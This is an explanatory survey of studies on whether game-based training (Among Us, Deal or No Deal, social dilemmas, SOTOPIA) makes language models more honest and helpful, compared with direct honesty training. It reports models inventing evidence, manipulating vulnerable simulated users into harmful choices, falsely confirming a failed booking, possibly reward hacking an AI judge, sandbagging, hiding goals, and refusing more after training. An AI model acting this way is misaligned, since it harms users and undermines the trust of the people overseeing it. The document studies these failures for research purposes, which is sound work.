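Each reviewer became more accurate after ten rounds of the game:

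| Reviewer | ARC-Challenge before | After | MMLU before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.9% | 85.0% | 62.7% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.2% | 86.2% | 42.4% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 59.8% | 86.0% | 46.2% | 68.7% |

ARC-Challenge is a test of school science, and MMLU is an easier version of MMLU-Pro. The weaker reviewers improved most and ended up close to the strongest, so much of the improvement may come from spreading the strongest one's knowledge to the others. The final majority vote scored 87.0 percent on ARC-Challenge, 9 points above the best competing method but only 4 points above Qwen alone before the game.

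The game adjusts the reviewers' answers without changing the models' parameters, so it can't make a model more honest on other tasks. The experiment measures accuracy, and "truthfulness" in the title refers to the incentives in the theory.

#### Training on peer scores

Qiu and colleagues trained a model on peer scores. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. To undo this, they used DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. The expert model that provided the peer scores had only 135 million parameters, but training on its scores recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as a judge.

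This comes closer to measuring honesty, because the model could give better answers before it learned to deceive. However, the answers for the new training came from four copies of Llama, only one of which was told to deceive. Scoring them mostly required identifying the copy that differed from the others, and the model could then recover by imitating the honest copies. When Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceivers, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored deceptive answers higher than honest ones once two or more of the four participants were deceptive. A smaller expert's scores clearly favoured honest answers until three of the four were deceptive.

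The method also works better in some subjects than others. Across domains, the correlation between peer scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In general knowledge, models tended to score higher in domains where they were less accurate. The training questions and the test questions came from the same collection of academic tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would be more honest under pressure from a user.

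### Rewarding a change in beliefs

In Among Us, as in Werewolf, a team can win despite bad advice. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) therefore rewarded crewmates for each message that moved their teammates towards the truth.

Their version had four crewmates and one impostor. Before the discussion and after every message, the program asked each crewmate who the impostor was and recorded the probability it gave to the right player. If *B* is the sum of these probabilities, the reward for a message is

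r = B(after) − B(before)

If three crewmates assign the real impostor probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 after it, the sum B rises from 0.9 to 1.3 and the crewmate who sent the message earns 0.4. Impostors receive the opposite reward. A separate loss teaches crewmates to listen by training them to name the real impostor before and after each message.

The full method won twice as many games as reinforcement learning with a reward for winning and completing tasks. Most of the improvement came from learning to listen, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. Over several rounds of training against impostors that were also learning, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 percent. These results measure the effect of training, unlike the Elo ratings for existing models.

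Sarkar and colleagues report that the crewmates still often made up evidence to get the real impostor voted out. They did this because the reward measures whether listeners reach the right conclusion, not whether the speaker's reasons are true.

Rewarding a crewmate for raising a teammate's belief in the true impostor's guilt also encourages exaggeration. Suppose the crewmate is 70 percent sure that Green is the impostor, and the teammate suspects Green and two other players equally. Saying "I suspect Green" raises the teammate's belief in Green's guilt by 0.1 and lowers it by 0.05 for each of the other two. Inventing a sighting of the murder raises it by 0.5 for Green and lowers it by 0.25 for each of the others. The expected reward is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.055 for the honest message and 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.275 for the lie. Rewarding the change in the logarithm of the teammate's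 belief would discourage overconfidence, but an invented sighting could still be the easiest way to move that belief to the right level.

Cooperation can also make communication unnecessary. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. This strategy won nearly every game at first but would fail against an impostor that knew the rule. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate unchanged, so the others had to work with a partner that didn't share their convention.

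Sarkar and colleagues tested the trained crewmates on different maps, numbers of tasks and team sizes, and the method's advantage generally held. All of these tests used versions of Among Us, so they don't show whether the crewmates would be more or less honest elsewhere. Sarkar and colleagues consider the invented evidence potentially dangerous outside the game and recommend training for truthfulness as well.

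One way to make honesty win would be to have a program check each claimed sighting against the game's record and subtract a penalty for false ones. In the example, the lie earns 0.22 more than the honest message. If the program caught half of the invented sightings, the penalty would have to be more than 0.44 for the honest message to earn more on average. A crewmate could still lie about its suspicions, which the record doesn't contain.

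## Do games make models more helpful, or only more agreeable?

A crewmate that reports only what it saw is honest, but its reports may not help the team much. Some games directly reward players for helping each other by giving them a shared score. But a game that rewards agreement or approval could instead teach a model to give in when it should object.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), Liao, Tomlin and Klein trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game that Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2017. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each knows what the items are worth to them but not to the other player. After talking, each privately submits a list of the items they will take. If the two lists add up exactly to the items available, the players score the value of their shares. Otherwise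 both get nothing.

A single number, λ, determines how far the players' interests coincide. If a player's own items are worth X and the other player's items are worth Y to that other player, the reward is

R = X + λY

The game is mixed-motive when λ is 0, fully cooperative when it is 1 and strictly competitive when it is −1.

Suppose Ann and Bob have to divide one book, two hats and three balls. The book is worth 4 points to Ann and 1 to Bob. Each hat is worth 3 to Ann and nothing to Bob, while each ball is worth 3 to Bob and nothing to Ann.

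| Result | Mixed: Ann, Bob | Cooperative: each player | Competitive: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes the book and hats, Bob the balls | 10, 9 | 19 | +1, −1 |
| Ann takes the hats, Bob the book and balls | 6, 10 | 16 | −4, +4 |
| The lists don't match | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The cooperative version can reward disagreement. If Bob asks for the book and Ann simply agrees, both earn 16. If she is helpful and explains that the book is worth more to her, both earn 19. But most of the reward comes from reaching any deal at all, so a model can improve a lot without learning to object in this way. In the competitive version, one player loses from any unequal deal and would do better to refuse it.

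Liao and colleagues trained a model with filtered behaviour cloning for up to ten rounds. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself, and they kept the dialogues with above-average scores for training. They also recruited about 60 people, who played 1,175 games against different versions of the model.

| Version | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With a person, before | With a person, after |
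|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The cooperative scores are higher partly because they count both players' items. When playing with copies of themselves, the trained models scored higher than untrained GPT-4, which averaged 4.3 in the mixed version and 8.8 in the cooperative one.

Competitive training didn't improve the model's performance against GPT-4, and in preliminary games with people the model failed to reach a deal about 95 percent of the time. It had learned to list the items the other player should receive instead of its own. This worked in self-play because two copies that both make this mistake still submit matching lists, but it rarely worked with other partners.

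### More deals, but not better ones

The result from cooperative play with people is the best evidence here that a game can make a model more helpful. Both players earned the same points, and each person received 10 cents per point, so higher scores raised the average bonus from about 46 cents a game to $1.16.

Liao and colleagues found that models earned more after training mainly because they completed more deals. In mixed games with people, the share that ended in agreement rose from 13.3 to 76.5 percent. The deals themselves improved only slightly. Dividing the average scores by these rates gives about 6.0 points per completed deal before training and 6.4 after. About two thirds of completed deals were efficient both before and after training, meaning that neither player could have scored more without the other scoring less.

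Much of this came from following instructions. The untrained model submitted invalid proposals, invented items and forgot what it had agreed to. The share of messages that GPT-4 labeled inconsistent fell from 27 to 6 percent in mixed games and from 24 to 4 percent in cooperative ones. This makes the model more useful, since users don't want an assistant that offers things that don't exist. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because the figure counts impossible offers and broken agreements as well as lies about an item's value.

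Self-play may not be necessary for these gains. Training on 300 games between people raised the model's score against people in the mixed version from 0.7 to 4.8, about as much as self-play did. Two rounds of self-play after that raised it to 5.7.

Training also changed how the models talked. In mixed games, their dialogues became shorter and used fewer different words. In cooperative games, their dialogues became longer, as the models often listed the exact value of every item to them. People sometimes didn't read long messages to the end, and the players then failed to reach a deal. Self-play doesn't discourage long messages, because a copy of the model reads them in full. After ten rounds, the cooperative model reached agreement in 91 percent of games with a copy of itself but only 64 percent with a person.

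### Why cooperating with everyone fails

The prisoner's dilemma separates cooperation from giving way more sharply. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the model's payoff and the second is its partner's:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Model defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

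Over ten rounds, a model that always cooperates earns nothing from a partner that always defects, while the partner earns 50. The partner has no reason to change, because cooperating would earn it only 30. A model that plays tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Against the same defector, it earns 9 and the partner earns 14, so the partner now has a reason to cooperate and earn 30 instead.

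Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained models on the repeated game with rewards based on moral theories. The utilitarian reward is based on the total payoff to both players, while the deontological reward depends on whether the player follows a rule, such as not betraying a partner who has cooperated.

The utilitarian model learned to cooperate with everyone because its reward favours cooperation even when the partner takes everything. When the partner defects, cooperating produces a total payoff of 5 and defecting produces only 2. A rule against betraying cooperators avoids this problem because it leaves the model free to defect against a defector.

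When a model acts for someone, being agreeable to the other side can make it less helpful. If it negotiates a repair bill for a user and accepts whatever the garage asks, the user will pay too much. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes from earlier studies that moral training can encourage cooperation but may also make models easier to exploit.

The behaviour that Tennant and colleagues trained carried over to four other games with similar payoff tables. *MoralReason* (2025) fairly objects that these games are too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned general moral principles. Choosing between two labelled actions is also very different from advising a user.

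A model can also cooperate for selfish reasons. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one model to care only about its own payoff and another to give weight to morality. Both offered equal splits in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. A selfish player might offer half just to avoid a refusal, so we can't tell from a fair offer which kind of model made it.

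### How ordinary training makes models greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning can remove the cooperative habits that models start with. They used GRPO and self-play to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three social dilemmas, rewarding each player for its own score. All the models learned to play greedily.

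One of the games, Trust-and-Split, gives each player a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than there are, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. Both hands become public before the next round, so a player can discover a lie and respond to it.

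With ten coins, the best joint result is for the player with the winning hand to take them all, for 100 points. Each player is equally likely to win, so each would average 50 points a round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points in a winning round and 5 in a losing one, for an average of 27.5. The GRPO models settled on this second result. They told each other their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins, so their honesty did not help their partners.

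Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' rewards, as in the cooperative version of Deal or No Deal, and with a third method called Advantage Alignment. These are the average rewards per round for different pairings:

| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
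| Summed reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The models trained on the summed reward scored almost perfectly with each other but badly against greedy partners. Against those partners, they would have averaged 25 if they had asked for every coin when they held the winning hand and none when they didn't. They averaged 17.5, which suggests that they gave way even in some rounds when the coins were worth more to them.

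#### Rewarding reciprocity

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced the third method for smaller neural networks. It changes how much credit a move receives:

A′ = A₁ + βγ · H · A₂

A₁ is the move's advantage for the model and A₂ is its advantage for the partner. H adds up the model's earlier advantages in the same game, with more weight on recent rounds. β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is the usual discount factor.

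Suppose that leaving the coins to the partner has an advantage of −0.5 for the model and +1 for the partner, and that βγ is 1. If the model has been doing well and H is +2, the total is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so training makes the model more likely to leave the coins. If the partner has been taking too much and H is −2, the total is −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, so training makes the model less likely to leave them. The model therefore learns to help partners who treat it well and to stop helping those who don't.

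Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy partners. More impressively, a new model trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment player learned to cooperate. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model instead learned to exploit its partner when it trained against a fixed copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. In some games Qwen held scissors against a known rock, wrote that scissors beat rock and requested more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. GPT-OSS-120B had been shown both hands and had surely learned the rules of rock-paper-scissors, so this looks more like excessive agreeableness than ignorance.

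Piche and colleagues trained models with a fixed number of rounds and report that using a random number made no difference in practice. In theory, a known last round should undermine cooperation, as in the repeated games described earlier. It evidently didn't do so here, but it might with a more capable model.

The method is also unreliable. Two of the eight Qwen training runs still became greedy, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, ended up producing malformed text. All the tests used two-player dilemmas. A model that withholds cooperation from a greedy opponent may be a good negotiator, but an assistant should still help a rude customer, and it is not known whether the training would make it less willing to do so.

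### Training on social role-play

SOTOPIA comes closer to ordinary conversation. Two characters talk, each with a private goal such as persuading the other or settling a disagreement. A language model then rates how well each character achieved its goal, along with qualities such as believability and the effect on the relationship. An earlier training method, SOTOPIA-π, trained a model to imitate conversations between stronger models and then its own best conversations.

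Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, rewarded individual remarks instead of whole conversations. After a conversation ended, GPT-4o estimated how much each remark had contributed to the result. The reward for a remark was

r = G · a

where G is the score for the conversation and a is the remark's contribution, from 0 to 1. A remark with a contribution of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 8 would earn 4. The researchers calculated this separately for achieving the goal, improving the relationship and gaining knowledge, put the three on a common scale and averaged them. A second model learned to predict these rewards from the conversation so far, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on its predictions with GRPO.

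On 14 difficult scenarios, with GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17 out of 10 for achieving its goal, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o in the same role. On the full set of 90 scenarios, it scored 8.31, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42) and another trained Qwen model (8.41).

Human raters saw less improvement than GPT-4o did:

| Training | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
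|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reinforcement learning, all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Adding the rewards for relationships and knowledge raised the ratings given by GPT-4o by 0.60 but those given by humans by only 0.09. GPT-4o had also supplied the labels behind the reward, so the model may have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. Yu and colleagues rule out reward hacking because the gains held with five judges and five partner models. But different language models can favor the same behavior, so the human ratings are a better check. They support about half of the improvement over SOTOPIA-π and very little of the gain from adding the two rewards.

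Rewarding only the relationship raised the goal score to 7.24, slightly more than rewarding the goal itself did. Friendliness may help people reach their goals, or it may make a judge more generous. The human ratings in the table can't show which, because they don't include the model rewarded only for the relationship.

The people in this test rated conversations between models, rather than talking to the trained model themselves or bringing it their own problems. The goal score also measures whether a character got what it wanted, which is not the same as helping the person it was talking to. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better result, and none of the three rewards measures whether a remark is true.

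### When approval is the reward

Training on user ratings seems to settle whose goal counts. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on the conversations that these users rated best and worst. The users wanted emotional support, a booking, advice on a risky decision or an opinion on politics.

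The model learned to please users at their expense. A recent organ transplant recipient who felt well asked about skipping a dose of an anti-rejection drug, and the model encouraged it. The model also told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small amount of heroin would help him through a critic's visit.

In one experiment, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful answers, and the model still learned to identify them while treating everyone else properly. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of good advice and the other two approve only of encouragement to do something harmful. A model that gives everyone good advice earns 98 approvals, but one that can tell the users apart and gives each the answer they prefer earns all 100. The average rating barely changes, so a developer who watches only the average could easily miss the problem.

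Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could make developers overconfident. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy.

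Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be open to manipulation, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such users but not how common they are. A social game in which the other player awards the points has the same weakness, since a model could learn to manipulate that player.

### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to sound friendly can do similar harm, even when no one rates its answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer tone without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, on the rewritten replies, then tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

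The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for questions without any personal context.

The researchers also trained two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so further training alone doesn't explain the harm. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They still had the knowledge, but used it less reliably when a user might not welcome the answer. The rewriting may have softened some corrections along with the tone, which would have taught the models to be less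 clear as well as warmer.

*Nature* published the study in April 2026 under the more cautious title *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026) gives the example of the false belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a myth, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response".

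None of this was game training, but researchers could test a game in the same way. SOTOPIA's relationship reward also encourages warmth, so they could ask a model the same questions before and after training on SOTOPIA, with and without a false belief stated by the user. If errors increased mainly when the user was wrong or upset, the game would have made the model more agreeable but less helpful.

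### Which rewards tell the two apart?

In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a simulated user wanted to book a table at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The booking system returned an error, along with an instruction not to give false information. The trained model congratulated the user and said the table was booked. A helpful assistant would have said the booking had failed and offered to try another restaurant.

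Different rewards would favour different answers:

| Source of the reward | False confirmation | Honest report and an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The user's rating straight after the reply | High | Lower |
| A judge who reads only the messages | High | Probably lower, since the goal looks unfinished |
| A program that checks whether the user has a table | None | High if the alternative works |
| The user's rating after the evening | Low | Higher |

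The cooperative version of Deal or No Deal resembles the third case. Its score depends on how the players divide the items, so charming the other player earns nothing unless it leads to a good deal. SOTOPIA is closer to the second case, because a judge decides how well the conversation went. Showing the judge the booking error would help only if the judge's instructions gave accuracy enough weight.

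Checking the result isn't always enough. If every restaurant is full, the model earns nothing whether it admits it couldn't book a table or claims it did. The reward then needs a separate penalty for claiming a booking that doesn't exist, much like a penalty for inventing a sighting in Among Us. For example, a real booking could earn 1 point, an honest failure 0 and a false confirmation −1.

The transplant patient is a harder case, because there is no booking record to check the advice against and the patient may be happy with it for days. A game could simulate the patient's health and score it at the end. The model would then lose points for encouraging the patient to skip a dose, even if the patient thanked it.

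## How do games compare with training for honesty and helpfulness directly?

Developers can train a model directly on conversations with patients instead of simulating a patient's health in a game. A grader then checks whether the model warned the patient not to skip a dose. Training on games is useful in practice only if it adds to what this direct training achieves or costs less.

### Rewarding the trait in realistic conversations

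*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model on 15 "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness. A language model wrote the training conversations, which cover 12 areas such as medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good reply. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial the assistant cited earlier is real. A good reply withdraws the claim and doesn't invent another citation.

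The researchers replaced 5 percent of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with these conversations. The baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computation, but only on the ordinary mix. The model trained on the conversations scored 0.607 out of 1 on new ones of the same kind, and the baseline scored 0.406.

The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 tests that other teams had built or OpenAI already used. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The model improved on MASK, DeceptionBench, a test of sycophancy and a test of reward hacking, though the paper shows those four results only in charts. On the 16 tests that use data from real users, the average gain was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 on the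 other 37. Constructed tests may therefore overstate the benefit in ordinary use.

In a control that matters for games, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. So practising difficult situations didn't make the model more honest or careful unless it was also rewarded for handling them well.

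In another version, all the trait conversations were about health. The model trained on them beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 for not cheating and from 0.595 to 0.663 for avoiding deception in its written reasoning. Good behaviour learned in one subject can apparently carry over to others, much as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment.

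#### More honest, or more likely to refuse?

After training, refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chat, so the researchers compared the two models on questions that both had answered. The trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110, but seven of those tests measure the traits it had trained on. The average gain on the other 13 works out at 0.061, and it almost disappears on several tests of deception.

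| Test | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait training | Score when both answered, baseline | Score when both answered, trait training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | 0.613 | 0.610 |
| Deception with images and text | 8.3% | 15.9% | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | 0.050 | 0.122 |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.145 | 0.364 |

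The comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because it leaves out every case where the model refused instead of deceiving someone. A refusal is usually better than a lie but less helpful than an honest answer. The first three rows give little sign that the model learned to give more honest answers. The improvement in coding is more convincing, since the model refused less there and still cheated less.

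#### Pressure to behave badly

The researchers then instructed both models to act as bad medical advisers. Across five health tests, the baseline's average fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Instructions to be a careful adviser helped both models by about the same amount, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore its instructions.

After further training on harmful medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment also fell less, by 0.08 compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The other experiments used a different baseline. Because this one had no reinforcement learning, ordinary reinforcement learning might provide some or all of the protection.

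OpenAI trained the model and ran the tests, many of which are its own. The error bars cover variation between test questions rather than between repeated training runs, so it is uncertain how reliably the method would work if the training were repeated. Still, the study tests for broad changes in behaviour far more thoroughly than any of the game experiments.

### Training a model to confess

Imitation can also improve honesty. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and changes to a model's internal activity. It counted any statement the model believes to be false as a lie, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

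They used five settings in which versions of Claude often lie:

- In questions from MASK, the prompt gives Claude a role and a reason to misstate a fact.
- Claude answers multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user reveals a harmful purpose.
- A model trained to do worse at mathematics without a password gives wrong answers.
- A model follows instructions written in a simple code but denies knowing about them.
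- A model tries to exploit supposed biases in its scoring system, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and hides this when asked about its goals.

Some of the honesty training resembled MASK, but none of it used the other situations. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.7 generate about 10,000 sets of harmful instructions, such as telling a car adviser to play down dangerous faults. In some examples, a user asks whether the adviser has deceptive instructions, and the model learns to say that it does. In others, the model has already given a false answer and learns to admit this when questioned.

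This training raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27 to 52 percent, and adding a prompt that encourages honesty raised it to 65 percent. The starting figure is a poor guide to how often Claude lies in normal use, because the researchers chose questions that produce lies. In the setting with harmful purposes, they kept only questions Claude had answered wrongly, so its honesty there began at zero.

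Three of the models had been trained to lie, and any further training might have made them forget how. Wang and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning on code, ordinary instructions and web text, all of which helped clearly less than the honesty data. The best combination of training and prompting reached about 80 percent or more in three settings, but honesty training got the model with the hidden goal to only 36 percent, compared with 10 percent for prompting.

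The post mentions two possible side effects, weaker general abilities and refusal of harmless role-play, but reports no measurements of either. Refusing role-play would matter for games, because a model that treats every bluff as a lie might refuse to play a werewolf. The scoring also risks rewarding help with harmful requests. In one question, a user who wants to steal a neighbour's Wi-Fi password asks which method works. The researchers forced Claude to choose an option and counted the correct choice as honest. If it weren't forced to choose, Claude would often refuse such a question, and many developers would prefer that it did.

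Every confession example includes something to confess, so the training could also teach a model to admit to things it hasn't done. False confessions can't explain the gains on mathematics or multiple-choice questions, where the model had to give correct answers, but they could matter to anyone questioning a model about its goals.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model can also mislead people by presenting a guess as a fact. Most training on questions with known answers encourages this, because a guess might earn a reward and an admission of ignorance never does. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, changed the rewards to

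- +1 for a correct answer
- 0 for saying "I don't know"
- −1 for a wrong answer

If the model's guess is correct with probability *q*, its average reward for guessing is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

A blind guess among four options has a *q* of 0.25 and earns −0.5 on average, so admitting ignorance is better. If the model can rule out two options, *q* is 0.5 and guessing is no better or worse than admitting ignorance. At a *q* of 0.7, guessing earns 0.4 on average. Guessing is therefore the better choice only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent.

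Under GRPO, these rewards make a model more willing to say "I don't know" on hard questions and less willing on easier ones. If a model answers a hard question eight times, with two correct answers, four wrong ones and two admissions of ignorance, the average reward is −0.25, so the admissions have an advantage of +0.25 before any division by the standard deviation. On an easier question with five correct answers, one wrong answer and two admissions, the average is 0.5 and the admissions have an advantage of −0.5.

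The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model had retrieved documents to read. The middle row gives −1 for anything except a correct answer.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Correct answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with rewarding only correct answers, TruthRL lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and halved the share of wrong answers. The loss of accuracy can be larger. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct answers fell from 22.7 to 18.6 percent across four sets of questions, although its wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 percent. The model had trained on only one of those four sets. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama's wrong answers fell from 16.3 to 12.7 percent and its correct answers rose slightly,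 so the effect of the training carried over at least a little beyond factual questions.

The model answered "I don't know" to 33.7 percent of the CRAG questions when that answer earned a reward of 0.5 instead of 0, and to 15.4 percent when it earned a penalty of 0.5. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also treats this reward as a way to trade accuracy against wrong answers. To limit the loss of helpfulness, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lowers the reward when a search agent refuses too many questions in a batch, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a reward for a useful clarification after the model declines.

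#### When the penalty disappears

A wrong answer about a medicine should cost more than one about a film. If a wrong answer earns −λ, guessing pays only when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 3 sets the threshold at 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90 percent. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that a larger penalty often has no effect in practice. Many versions of GRPO, including the one in TruthRL, divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group contains six wrong answers and two admissions of ignorance. With a penalty of 1, the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73. With a penalty of 9, each reward's difference from the mean is nine times as large, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same.

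Only a group with all three outcomes preserves some of the difference, and such groups were rare. He and colleagues removed the division and limited the largest penalties in another way. They could then state a target accuracy in the prompt and have one model adjust to it. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions a small Qwen model declined rose from about 19 to 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still well short of the 90 percent target.

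These methods improve how a model handles uncertainty, which is only part of honesty. A model could admit ignorance whenever it should and still lie about a figure it knows when writing a press release. None of the results above comes from a test that gives the model a reason to lie.

### Four differences

The direct methods differ from training on competitive games such as Werewolf and Diplomacy in what they reward, where their data comes from, how they can go wrong and how widely researchers have tested the results.

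| | Competitive games | Trait conversations | Confession training | Rewarding "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reward name the trait? | No, it counts wins or points | Yes, in written criteria | The examples show it, with no separate reward | Partly, through the cost of wrong answers |
| Supply of data | Endless play, but new games need checking | Written by a language model | Written by a language model | Questions with known answers |
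| Risk of teaching the opposite | Lies that win | Needless refusals | False confessions | Declining questions it could answer |
| Tests outside the training | Mostly reasoning, few of honesty | 53 tests of alignment and benefit | Five settings with lies | Other factual questions and mathematics |

The most important difference is probably which behavior is rewarded. When OpenAI kept the conversations and changed the reward, the benefits disappeared. So a game about negotiation or trust is unlikely to teach honesty just because honesty is relevant to it. In Among Us, for example, crewmates invented evidence.

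A program can generate any number of Diplomacy games, but this is a smaller advantage than it seems. OpenAI got broad effects by changing only 5 percent of a training mix, and a language model can write more conversations when developers need them. Those conversations also need a grader, whose mistakes the model being trained can learn to exploit. A game doesn't need a grader if its rules determine the score.

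A persuasive lie is a more serious risk than excessive refusal. A model that refuses too often is annoying and sometimes harmful, but users can usually see that it has refused, whereas they may never notice the lie. Direct training could still teach a model to look honest to its grader, so OpenAI checked whether another model could detect bad behaviour from the trained model's written reasoning. In all three tests, it did so at least as well as for the baseline.

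As for testing, the lack of honesty results for games is no evidence that they fail, because few researchers have looked for any.

### What games could add

Games have an advantage over a set of written conversations when a program awards the points, because the model has no judge to flatter. OpenAI's trait training relies on graded criteria, so its model could learn to please the grader, as may have happened in SOTOPIA.

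A choice in a game can also have consequences much later. In Diplomacy, a promise made in the second phase may affect who offers support in the eighth. TruthRL scores one answer at a time, and in the confession examples the model answers questions about instructions or a lie from immediately before. An assistant that works for days might need practice at keeping commitments when circumstances change, and that is hard to recreate in a short conversation.

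Games can also use an opponent that learns, such as the sneaky prover, which can keep finding new weaknesses, while a fixed set of examples stops being useful once the model handles all of them well. This could help a model or grader recognise deception, provided the final model doesn't also pick up the opponent's deceptive habits.

A less obvious advantage of games is that they record the truth. Wang and colleagues had difficulty deciding which of their models' false statements were lies, and weren't always confident in their labels. The password-locked model, for example, may have believed some of its wrong answers. A false report in Among Us can also be a mistake, but the game's record at least shows what information the player received.

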